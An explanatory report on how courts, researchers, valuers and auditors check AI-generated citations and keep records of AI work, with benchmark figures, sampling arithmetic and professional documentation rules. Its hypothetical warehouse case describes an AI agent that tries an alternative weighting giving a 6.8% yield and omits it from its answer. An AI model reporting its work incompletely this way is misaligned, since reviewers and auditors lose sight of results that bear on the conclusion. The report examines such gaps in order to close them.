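Certification is the easiest remedy for a court to impose. The Fifth Circuit, Elrod's court, once proposed requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output for accuracy. It dropped the idea after people pointed out in many of the thirteen comments that lawyers already had to file accurate documents. Sethi's case supports the critics, because he was already vouching for his citations when he signed, and he signed without reading them.

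A certificate can still help if its wording names a specific task that the signer might otherwise skip. The Ninth Circuit ordered Sethi's firm to certify for two years that all citations and quotations "refer to existing authority". Sethi could honestly have signed that about *Udo*, although Howe could not have signed it about his quotations. Florida's Supreme Court chose better wording in May 2026. Under its amended rules, each filing must include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which should cover misstated holdings as well. An older copy of Charlotin's database lists a Georgia lawyer who must swear with every filing that he has personally checked each citation and quotation.

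Requiring writers to attach their sources gives other people something to check. The order in *Whiting* was close to ideal because it required copies from Westlaw or Lexis with the quoted passages highlighted, and a writer can't highlight a passage that isn't in the source. Requiring copies from a database also matters because the lawyers in *Mata* filed copies that ChatGPT had written. Hyperlinks are easier for the reader but can mislead. UNC Law Library notes that both databases have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same volume and page number.

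Automated checkers work best on the simplest problem, which is whether a cited case exists. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A missing match doesn't prove fabrication, since no collection is complete. Hicks (2026) states in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool does not test whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Other programs, called citators, flag cases that a later court has overturned. Some newer tools also try to judge whether a case supports the point. Charlotin built one that reported at least two fake citations and several misrepresentations in a brief from a Kansas case, where the judge had not determined whether the brief contained fake citations. A person would still have to confirm those findings.

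| Remedy | Source does not exist | Real source, invented quotation | Real source, no support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate that authorities exist | Yes, if the signer looks them up | Only if it covers quotations | No |
| Certificate that they are accurately cited | Yes, if the signer looks them up | Yes, if the signer compares the words | Yes, if the signer reads them |
| Database copies with quotations highlighted | Yes | Yes | Only if someone reads the copies |
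| Automated lookup | Usually | No | No |
| Reading the source against the claim | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Ontario's rules are unusual because they cover experts as well as lawyers. Since December 2024, lawyers who file a written argument there have had to certify that they are satisfied every authority in it is authentic. Experts must give a similar certificate for the authorities, documents and records cited in their reports. Such a rule would have made Jeff Hancock look up the two non-existent articles cited in his Minnesota declaration. It also covers academic papers and market surveys, which a search of court cases would miss.

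But "authentic" means only that the document is genuine. The valuer in the warehouse example could truthfully certify the market survey as authentic even though her AI agent took the wrong yield from it. Robert Joiner's experts could have certified their sources too, since the four studies they cited were all real.

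## How often do AI citations fail to support the claim, and how many must be checked?

Court decisions can't give an error rate for AI citations, but researchers can measure one by setting the task themselves and checking every citation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. About a quarter of the early GPT-3.5 citations were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. This rise casts some doubt on Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent fall in court cases, although newer models have come out since.

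A real case that had nothing to do with the argument would have passed this test, so measuring support takes a different method.

### What the percentages count

The usual method is to split a report into claims, pair each claim with the passage it cites, and label whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. Many researchers add a label for partial support.

Citation recall is the percentage of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation, and citation precision is the percentage of citations that are accurate. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), the claim-by-claim versions of both measures come from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark.

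Suppose a consultant's report makes ten claims that need a source. Six have one citation each, and five of those citations support their claims. Precision is 5 out of 6, or 83%, but recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%. If the consultant deletes the bad citation but keeps the claim, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 50%. A vendor who advertises only precision could be selling a tool that leaves half its claims unsupported.

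The standard for an accurate citation also varies. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its AI judge, the model that assigns the labels, to accept a citation if the passage supports some key points of the claim. The market survey in the warehouse example might pass under this standard because it gives a yield of 7.5%, though not for warehouses.

Whether a source supports a claim is also a different question from whether the claim is true. *ReportBench* (2025) checks cited statements against their sources and uncited statements for accuracy. For OpenAI's research agent, 79% of cited statements matched their sources, and AI models with web access judged 96% of uncited statements to be true. For Google's agent, the figures were 73% and 92%. The uncited statements may have been common knowledge, so these results don't show that citing a source makes a claim worse.

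### What the tests have found

The best-known early test covered legal research tools that search a database before they answer. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these tools (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They had registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones that would make the tools look bad. The set included bar exam questions, disagreements between courts and questions built on a false premise. Legally trained researchers scored each answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Another scorer, who had not seen the original labels, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

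The tools erred on 17% to 33% of the questions, with Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI at the low end and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research at the high end. In one answer, the Westlaw tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had held. Lexis+ AI presented one ruling as good law while citing the case that had overturned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source should be labeled as supporting a claim only if it has authority in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

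These rates are per answer, not per citation. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to include a mistake. Ask Practical Law AI gave no complete answer to 62% of the questions, which partly explains its low error rate. The products have since changed, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

Research agents write longer reports with many more citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. More searching lowered this support rate. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150,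 the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

I would not use the lower scores to estimate how many claims are false. Onweller and colleagues marked a claim as unsupported whenever the AI judge was uncertain. They also assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, which may include some it was not meant to cover.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) investigated low recall by tracing errors through three open-source research systems, in which several agents pass notes to one another before one writes the report. On 20 tasks, the systems' recall was 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. In the best system, made by Nvidia, about 31% of the errors were claims that went beyond the material the agent had been given. In the rest, the support existed but the report cited too little of it or none. A reviewer can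 add a missing citation in minutes. The worst system ran on a small model, and 95% of its errors were unsupported claims, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. A reviewer has to remove an invented statistic.

Even an exact quotation often fails to support the whole claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Nearly all the others had partial support. For example, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quoted recommendation for aspirin did not include the week. The best model's quotations fully supported 78.3% of its claims.

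When an AI judge searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. So the evidence was usually there, but a reader would have had to open the guideline to find it. The judge's labels are fairly trustworthy, since they agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

A model can also quote a source accurately but misjudge its importance. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three AI tools on 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to storms in Europe. An earlier human review had found that 18 articles discussed it in substance and 84 only in passing. Every quotation from Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, was accurate, but it classed 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Claude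 Code, running Opus 5, misclassified 34 of them in the same way. An expert who relied on Codex would tell a court that 84 articles discuss the plume in substance, when only 18 do.

One tool also described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but the original 1968 definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A support check would have passed the tool's sentence because several of the articles describe the plume the same way.

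### An agent that sends claims back

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could sort claims for review. It used 2,335 claims from three public datasets: 500 from professional fact-checks, 1,535 about the climate and 300 from science. The agent saw each claim and a packet of evidence, but not the label that other people had assigned earlier. It decided whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, was missing or was mixed, and recorded its confidence and a short reason. Under the study's procedure, any claim not judged "supported" went back to its author, but no real authors took part.

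| | Sent back | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a problem | 1,270 | 165 | 1,435 |
| Supported claims | 295 | 605 | 900 |
| Total | 1,565 | 770 | 2,335 |

The agent caught 88.5% of the problem claims but also flagged a third of the good ones. An author who trusted it would review 1,565 claims instead of 2,335, a third fewer. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes for each similar judgment. At that speed, the review would take about 261 hours instead of 389.

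This saving meant missing problems in 165 of the 770 claims left alone (21%), which is far too many for anyone to sign without checking. Most of these, 133, were climate claims, which often require a reader to combine several pieces of evidence. The agent also recognised only 44 of the 192 cases of mixed evidence, although it could still send such a claim back under another label.

Even so, the agent was much better than a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The classifier sent back almost the same number of claims, 1,585, but caught 232 fewer of the bad ones.

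The results depend heavily on what share of the draft's claims are bad. In this benchmark, 61% had a problem. Suppose a more careful draft has 50 bad claims out of 1,000, and the agent performs at the same rates. It would send back about 44 bad claims and 311 good ones, or about seven false alarms for every real problem. Of the 645 claims it left alone, only about 6, or less than 1%, would be bad. The draft's author might be happy with that, as long as the tedium of the false alarms didn't lead to careless reviewing.

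The rates may not carry over to real use, because Chen and colleagues supplied the evidence, whereas a real agent has to find it. They also don't name the model, which may have seen these public datasets in training.

### How many citations to check by hand

A reviewer without such an agent might check a random sample. Suppose a report has 100 citations, five of them bad, and the reviewer checks 20. The first bad citation has an 80 in 100 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, 79 of the remaining 99 places are outside the sample, so the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on:

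(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The reviewer would miss all five bad citations about 32% of the time. In general, if K of N citations are bad, a sample of n misses all of them with probability C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The probability is 5.1% with 44 checks and 4.6% with 45, so the reviewer must check 45 of the 100 to bring the risk below 5%.

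This assumes the reviewer recognises every bad citation in the sample. If the reviewer misses one in five, the risk with 45 checks rises to about 10%.

On average, a sample of 45 contains 2.25 of the five bad citations, and the others stay in the report unless the reviewer checks the remaining citations. A sample of 45 with no bad citations is good evidence that the report has fewer than five, but there could easily be one or two.

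Sampling works much better when many citations are bad. If 25 of the 100 citations were bad, ten checks would bring the risk of missing them all below 5%. Given the rates that Onweller and colleagues found, a reviewer could often learn within an hour or two that an unedited AI draft needs a full check. Showing that a report is nearly clean takes far more work, because if only one citation is bad, the reviewer has to check 96 to bring the risk of missing it below 5%.

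These calculations treat all citations as equally important, which they rarely are. Suppose the market survey is one of 100 citations in the warehouse report. A random sample of 45 would miss it 55% of the time, and 45 good results elsewhere would give almost no evidence about whether the survey supports the yield. With the correct income of $150,000, a yield of 7.5% instead of 6.5% lowers the value by about $300,000. The valuer therefore has to read that page regardless of the sample results. A sensible plan is to check every citation that could change the conclusion and sample the others.

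### Can another model do the checking?

AI checkers may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the text. If two checkers each miss 20% of bad citations and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. But if they always miss the same citations, 20% still get through after the second check.

Some evidence suggests that AI models may miss errors when they check AI-written work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. On medical image questions, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when they did not know it was theirs. Using a better model to write the answers may not make checking easier, since *Variation in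 Verification* (2025) found that better models' errors are harder to detect.

However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models made mostly different mistakes when they graded research reports, with their sets of errors overlapping by 16.1% on average. This is compatible with the first finding, because two models may rarely fail on the same item but still tend to give the same answer when they do. The overlap matters more to someone choosing a second checker, but it seems to vary with the task, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a quite different kind of AI judge.

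A checker that opens the cited source can give more than a second opinion, because it has evidence that the author model may never have used. Liu and colleagues tested this on legal excerpts in which most of the errors were planted. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors from the text alone and 84.4% when it could search case databases and the web. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), current models rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims about cited papers when they checked the claims in a separate step, although other models had decided which claims were wrong.

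Searching also introduces mistakes. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged in Liu and colleagues' test contained an error. Some false alarms occurred because real cases were missing from the free database. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was correct in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. A lawyer would prefer Claude Code to get a short list of flags and GPT-5 to miss as few errors as possible.

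A model can miss a bad citation even when it has the cited text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered some of a set of real legal citations and gave 14 model configurations the text at each cited location. The models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time when the citation pointed to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions when just the page number within the same case was wrong. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. Telling them to verify support on the cited page helped, but it also made them reject more good citations.

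An AI checker could accept the warehouse valuer's 7.5% for the same reason, since the survey she cited is on the right topic.

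## What must valuers and auditors keep on file, and do those rules reach AI work?

A person or model checking the warehouse valuer's yield can use only the records she kept. Valuers and auditors had record-keeping rules long before AI tools could draft their work. Those rules clearly cover the data and reasoning behind a signed figure, whatever tool produced it. They are much less clear about how an AI tool reached its answer, and least clear about AI answers that nobody used.

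### What an American valuer must keep

American valuers, or appraisers, follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP). According to the Appraisal Standards Board's *New edition will be effective January 1, 2024* (2023), the current edition has no end date, unlike earlier ones. Its Record Keeping Rule requires a workfile for every appraisal and every review of another appraiser's work. McKissock's *USPAP RECORD KEEPING RULE*, a guide from a training company, lists the contents:

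- the client's name and the identity of any other intended users
- an exact copy of every written report
- a certification that the appraiser has signed and dated, plus a summary of any oral report and a summary or transcript of any testimony
- all other material "necessary to support" the appraiser's opinions and conclusions and to show that she complied with USPAP, or references to where that material is

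An appraiser must have a workfile containing the supporting evidence before she sends a report or tells anyone the result. She must keep the file for five years, or for two years after the end of any court case in which she testified about the work, whichever is longer. McKissock recommends keeping it longer, since state regulators can act after five years and the time limits for lawsuits vary.

The phrase "necessary to support" means that the signed conclusion determines what the file must contain. For the warehouse, that includes the rent, the owner's costs, the sales behind the yield and the reasons for using them. A file that contains only "6.5%, from market evidence" is not enough because a reader can't trace the figure to any evidence. But the phrase doesn't obviously cover a calculation that the valuer tried and dropped, since her conclusion doesn't rest on it.

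The file must also show that the appraiser complied with USPAP. USPAP expects her to verify and analyse her data, so the file should contain some sign that she did. A complete copy of an AI agent's output is not evidence that anyone checked it.

The rule also lets her keep references instead of copies. McKissock gives the example of noting the listing numbers of comparable sales, but warns that the listings must stay available for the whole retention period. That works for a property database, but with a chatbot she needs to save the output itself. A link to a saved chat can stop working, and if she asks the question again she may get a different answer, or none if the provider has retired the model.

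### Guidance for valuers who use AI

The Appraisal Standards Board has written guidance on such tools, Advisory Opinion 41. Comments on the first draft closed on 2 February 2026, according to a summary by the Texas appraisal regulator, TALCB. The National Association of Realtors says on its website that it found some of the first draft's language potentially confusing but praised a second draft as clearer. The board adopted the opinion on 16 April, according to a newsletter in the May meeting papers of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026). An advisory opinion illustrates how existing standards apply and creates no new ones.

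The second draft, dated 12 March, appears in earlier meeting papers of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026). What an appraiser must keep under this draft depends on what she did with the tool's output. If she relied on it, the file must show how she used it, and this may include the output, the data, the prompts and her own analysis. If she looked at the output but did not rely on it, what she must keep depends on what her peers would do and what the report's users would expect. A short note on why she rejected it may be enough. She does not need to record her use of a program that only corrected her grammar.

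One question in the draft is about an appraiser who used generative AI to adjust the price of a comparable sale. The answer suggests saving the output, enough of the prompts to show how she instructed the tool, and an explanation of how she used the result. But it calls these examples of things she "may need to retain", so an appraiser who saved no prompts hasn't clearly broken a rule. If her report already adequately explains the tool's contribution, a copy of the report may be enough.

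In another question, nearly identical to the warehouse case, an appraiser gets a capitalization rate (the yield in our example) from a generative AI tool. According to the draft, this is no different from taking a published rate from a data vendor, because either way she must decide whether someone else's information is good enough to use. This is right about responsibility, and it would make the warehouse valuer answerable for the 7.5%. But the chatbot's rate is harder to check. The bank's reviewer can look up a published rate three years later, perhaps with an account of how the vendor calculated it, while the chatbot's rate may survive only in the valuer's own copy. To be equally accountable for both rates, the valuer therefore needs a fuller record of the chatbot's.

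Under the draft, an appraiser can rely on old tests of a tool in a new job only if they are still current and fit the new problem. This is sensible, since tests on offices would be little evidence of how well the tool works on warehouses.

The American Society of Appraisers (2026), a professional association, issued a statement on 28 January that recommends wording for reports but does not require it. An appraiser who follows it tells readers that some data "may have come from sources that employ artificial intelligence" and that she has confirmed, as far as possible and appropriate, the data with a substantial impact. Those sentences could go in any of her reports, and the bank would learn nothing from them about the 7.5%. The useful part is her promise to explain any significant direct use of AI in more detail elsewhere in the report.

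The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a British body with members worldwide, has gone further by issuing a standard on AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), which has bound members since 9 March 2026. It applies when AI output has a material impact on the service, for example when a surveyor relies on an AI summary of documents to write a report. The firm must keep a register of the AI systems it uses this way, with each system's purpose, date of first use and next review date. It must also record why AI was the right tool for the task, and review a register of AI risks at least quarterly.

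The most useful requirement is a written decision about whether the output is reliable. It must give the assumptions, any concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must write or supervise it and accept responsibility. The requirement might well have caught the warehouse error, because the valuer would have had a good reason to open the survey if she had had to write "assumes the survey's 7.5% applies to warehouses". Clients can also request written information about these decisions, whereas a USPAP workfile is mainly for regulators and courts.

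The RICS standard covers the raw material in much less detail. It calls for a decision about the output but doesn't list the prompt or the model version among the things to record. A surveyor could comply by recording careful reasoning about an AI answer, even if no one can later see that answer in context.

Firms that produce AI outputs in bulk can check random samples instead of writing a decision about each output. The standard sets no sample size, but a small sample can miss rare errors in valuations, just as it can in citations.

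### What auditors must keep

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. *AS 1215*, its standard on audit documentation, requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job can understand what the team did, when and how extensively they did it, what they found and what they concluded. The file must also show who did the work and when, and who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor is someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry.

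USPAP requires the file to support the valuer's conclusion. AS 1215 requires that someone with no connection to the audit be able to understand the work from the file alone, without asking questions. A file that makes sense only to its author is therefore less likely to meet AS 1215 than USPAP. If a gap appears after the file closes, the auditor must prove with other persuasive evidence that the team did the work. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough alone.

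The file must also include any information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter. This goes beyond what is "necessary to support" the conclusion. Auditors must also record disagreements within the team about significant matters and how the team settled them.

When auditors inspect a sample of documents, AS 1215 lets them record the selection rule instead of each item. One of its examples is every 40th sales invoice, starting with number 452, which is enough for a reader to identify the sample. Nobody could identify the sample from a note that "the AI tool selected the 60 riskiest invoices", so an auditor who lets a model choose needs to list the invoices.

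AS 1215 used to allow 45 days after the report's release to assemble the final file. The limit is now 14 days. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 at firms that audited more than 100 listed companies in 2024, and a year later at the rest. Most smaller firms will therefore meet it for the first time in early 2027, when they sign off accounts for 2026. (A revised text of AS 1215 takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the 14-day limit does not depend on that date.)

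Once the file is complete, auditors may not delete anything from it for seven years. They can add to it if they record the date, the preparer's name, and the reason. The shorter deadline leaves less time to rebuild a missing record from memory. A firm that waits until the final two weeks to export its AI chats may find that some are already gone.

Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 230, which has almost the same test of an experienced auditor with no connection to the job. It ordinarily allows 60 days to assemble the file, and it also treats oral explanations as inadequate on their own. Its rules on discarded work are different. Auditors must document how they dealt with information that contradicts their conclusion on a significant matter, but they need not keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, and they could easily treat an AI tool's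 early answers as superseded drafts.

### How far the audit rules reach AI

The PCAOB has also amended AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence, as part of changes on auditors' use of software to analyse electronic information. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, points out in a 2026 overview that the changes do not cover AI specifically. A new paragraph, .10A, applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. It covers electronic information, such as purchase orders, that a company received from outsiders and gave to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company processed it, then test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it.

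If the company uses an AI tool to copy figures from suppliers' PDF invoices into a spreadsheet, paragraph .10A appears to cover it, because copying the figures is processing and a misread figure is a change. The paragraph does not cover an AI tool that the auditor then runs on the spreadsheet. A companion change to AS 2301, the standard on responding to risks, comes closer to covering the auditor's tool. It requires an auditor who uses software to pick out items in detailed testing to investigate whether those items point to misstatements or weak controls.

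The PCAOB soon softened the testing requirement in paragraph .10A. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets an auditor skip the separate test if she concludes there is no more than a remote possibility that a change made the information unreliable. PCAOB staff then published worked examples (PCAOB, 2025). An auditor who skips the test still has to document her work under AS 1215, so the file should show why she thought the possibility was remote.

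The PCAOB has mostly reported what firms told it about auditors' use of generative AI. Its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) found that firms used such tools mainly for administration and research. Firms said that a team member who uses one remains responsible for the results and the documentation, and that supervisors should review the work as carefully as any other. Some firms were designing tools to record the source data behind an answer. These staff observations are not binding.

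The firms also told the staff that existing standards did not prevent them from using AI. But CalCPA notes that the PCAOB has never formally confirmed this, so firms are relying on an assumption. The regulator has been asking for views, and *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that dozens of letters urged it to make AI and private equity top priorities. In June the PCAOB set up a process for firms to consult it (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*), which CalCPA expects to handle new questions about AI. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The PCAOB updated its agendas on 1 October (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

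A separate standard on firms' quality control, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). It covers a firm's technology, among other things, so it may influence which AI tools the firm approves, but it is less likely to determine what goes into the file for an individual audit.

Inspectors are evidently applying existing standards to AI work without waiting for a rule about AI. CalCPA reports that they found problems where firms had used AI to spot unusual journal entries, the bookkeeping entries that can conceal fraud. The firms had not documented how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated its false alarms. CalCPA says this counts as a deficiency even if the tool's output was correct. It doesn't say how many cases there were, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

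American auditors of private companies follow a similar documentation standard, AU-C 230, from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). CalCPA believes a note reading "AI tool was used" would not satisfy it, because a stranger could not tell what the tool did or why the auditor believed the result. The AICPA added a practice aid in October. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one part on companies' use of AI in their accounts and another on auditors' use of it in their work.

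### What a laboratory would keep

Laboratories keep records to a stricter standard. Inspectors of drug research want entries to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. In American safety studies, staff must record data directly and promptly, then date and sign each entry. If they correct an entry, they must keep the original readable and give a reason for the change.

A summary written afterwards can be attributable and accurate, but it is neither contemporaneous nor original. Suppose a chemist tests a batch of tablets four times, gets three failures and a pass, and accurately reports only the pass. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this "testing into compliance" and forbids it. An inspector can detect it only from the original readings, because the person writing the summary already knows which result she wants to report.

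AS 1215 does not prohibit an auditor from discarding a working paper before the file closes, up to 14 days after the report, as long as what remains meets the standard. A laboratory entry, by contrast, is protected from being discarded as soon as someone makes it.

Applying the laboratory rule to everything a valuer thinks would be silly, because she considers and abandons ideas all day and nobody would benefit from reading them. But an agent's run is closer to an instrument reading, and software can record it at the time with little effort from her. That recording may still be incomplete or untrustworthy.

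### One analysis, two files

Suppose a property fund owns the warehouse and reports its buildings at market value, and the warehouse is a significant matter in the audit. The valuer asks an AI agent to estimate the yield. The first attempt stops when the sales database times out. On the next attempt, the agent finds 20 recent sales with an average yield of 7.0%. Dividing the income of $150,000 by that yield gives a value of $2.14 million.

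The valuer notices that five of the 20 buildings had leases about to expire. Buyers had wanted a higher return on these, 8.5% on average. She tells the agent to leave them out, and the other 15 average 6.5%, which gives a value of $2.31 million. The agent also tried giving larger buildings more weight, which produced 6.8%, but it did not mention this in its answer.

Suppose an audit team member tests the fund's figure using the same agent in the same way and gets the same results. The two main rules would treat the records roughly as follows.

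| Item | Valuer's workfile (USPAP) | Auditor's file (AS 1215) |
|---|---|---|
| The income and the 15 sales | Required, but references will do | Required, with the sales identified |
| The reason for dropping five sales | Required, since the 6.5% depends on it | Required |
| Who did the work and who reviewed it | A signed certification | Names and dates |
| The prompts | Something she "may need" to keep, in the March draft | Not mentioned |
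| The model version | Something she may disclose if relevant, in the March draft | Not mentioned |
| The 7.0% result, seen and rejected | Depends on peers and users | Required if it contradicts the conclusion |
| The 6.8% result, which nobody saw | Not addressed | Apparently not required |
| The run that timed out | Not addressed | Only if it caused significant difficulty |

Both rules therefore cover the data and the reasoning. Dropping the five sales was reasonable, but it raised the value by about $165,000, and a reader of either file should be able to see that choice and disagree with it.

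Whether the prompt must be kept is less clear than the table suggests. AS 1215 doesn't mention prompts, but it requires that an outsider be able to understand the procedure, which sometimes consists of the prompt itself. "Find comparable sales" and "find sales that support $2.31 million" might return the same 15 buildings, but only the first is a fair test, and experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the difference in wording can change an agent's verdict. An auditor probably could not meet the requirement without keeping the prompt or an accurate account of it. This doesn't settle whether a court could order an auditor or valuer to hand it over.

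The model version matters less here. Neither rule requires reperformance, and a reviewer with the 15 sales can calculate the average without a model. The version matters much more if the valuer or auditor relies on the tool's reliability to support the conclusion, because a validation study covers only the version it tested.

AS 1215 is clearly better on the 7.0%, because the auditor has to keep that figure if it contradicts the conclusion on a significant matter. The valuer can ask what her peers would do, but there may be no settled practice while AI tools are still new. A further Securities and Exchange Commission rule, mentioned in a footnote to AS 1215, requires auditors to keep communications and other records that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or data related to the audit. Read literally, this covers a chat in which a model analyses the sales. However, when the Commission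 adopted the rule in 2003, it said that superseded drafts generally fall outside it unless they contradict the final conclusions on a significant matter.

The 6.8% result is the hardest case. AS 1215 covers contrary information that "the auditor has identified". If a junior team member had tried the weighting and got 6.8%, she would have identified it, and the firm could not easily claim ignorance. An AI agent is not a team member, so if it gets the same result and does not report it, nobody seems to have identified anything. A firm that gives the work to an agent instead of a junior may therefore have to keep less on file, even though the agent can try a hundred weightings in the time the junior needs for one.

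The line for who performed the work has a similar weakness. It will name the team member who typed the request, as the firms told PCAOB staff it should, but it won't show whether that person spent ten seconds or a day on the sales.

### Should the rules mention AI at all?

Many people in both professions prefer rules that don't depend on the technology. Hogan (2026), in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers*, writes that appraisers, not tools, do appraisals. Hogan is chief appraiser at Valligent, a valuation company that promotes such tools, but the point still holds. A valuer who is responsible for a bad figure from a spreadsheet should be equally responsible for one from a chatbot.

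Rules about particular tools also go out of date. The March draft proposed retiring Advisory Opinion 18, a 1998 opinion on automated valuation models, and Advisory Opinion 37, a 2018 opinion on regression and similar tools, because technology had changed and the new opinion covered most of the same material. Hogan writes that the board has since retired both. A rule about saving "the prompt" could become outdated just as quickly, since AI agents now write instructions for other agents. RICS sets requirements without technical detail, as Ward (2026) explains in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, and plans to review its standard regularly.

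According to CalCPA, a PCAOB board member warned that inspectors might want to "turn over every rock" in the documentation of AI models. Defending AI-assisted testing could then cost more than checking a small sample by hand, and auditors might go back to small samples even when software could have examined every entry.

Those who want specific rules can point to the same inspections, which found that firms hadn't recorded how they set up their AI tools even though the standards already applied to them. The firms may have been careless, or they may not have known what inspectors expected. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, asked for "clear principle-based guidance" on validating models, documentation and quality control. A firm that learns from an inspection that it should have saved a tool's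 settings usually can't recover them.

The general rules also suit older tools better than newer ones. When an auditor saves a spreadsheet, she automatically keeps a record of her method, because the file includes formulas that will give the same answer next year. But if she pastes a chatbot's answer into a memo, she keeps no record of how it was produced unless someone has told her to save that too.

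A short list of AI records to keep, in guidance that the regulator can easily revise, would deal with most of this. Advisory Opinion 41 already has roughly that form, but it would be more useful if its March wording said "should" instead of "may" and "might". The list should include prompts and settings because they are lost unless someone saves them.

Rejected results, however, don't need a rule about AI. A valuer with three spreadsheets can also keep only the one her client likes, and AI has just made this easier. A general rule could require professionals to record any other result they or their tools obtained on a point that decides the conclusion, and why they didn't use it. In the warehouse file, that would take two lines, one for the 7.0% and one for the 6.8%. The valuer could write the first from memory, but she could write the second only if her software had shown her that result.

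## Must experts keep and disclose their prompts and chat logs?

A valuer can leave a slanted prompt or a rejected result out of her file without clearly breaking a rule, but in a lawsuit the other side can ask for them. Josh Autenrieth, an engineer, had to produce his ChatGPT conversations in a Texas case about a factory explosion.

In January 2020, propylene leaked overnight at Watson Grinding in Houston, and no alarm sounded. A worker switched on a light and the gas exploded, killing three people. Survivors and neighbours sued 3M, which had serviced the gas detection system. 3M blamed Watson and paid an expert, Autenrieth, $90,000 for a 30-page report, at $475 an hour.

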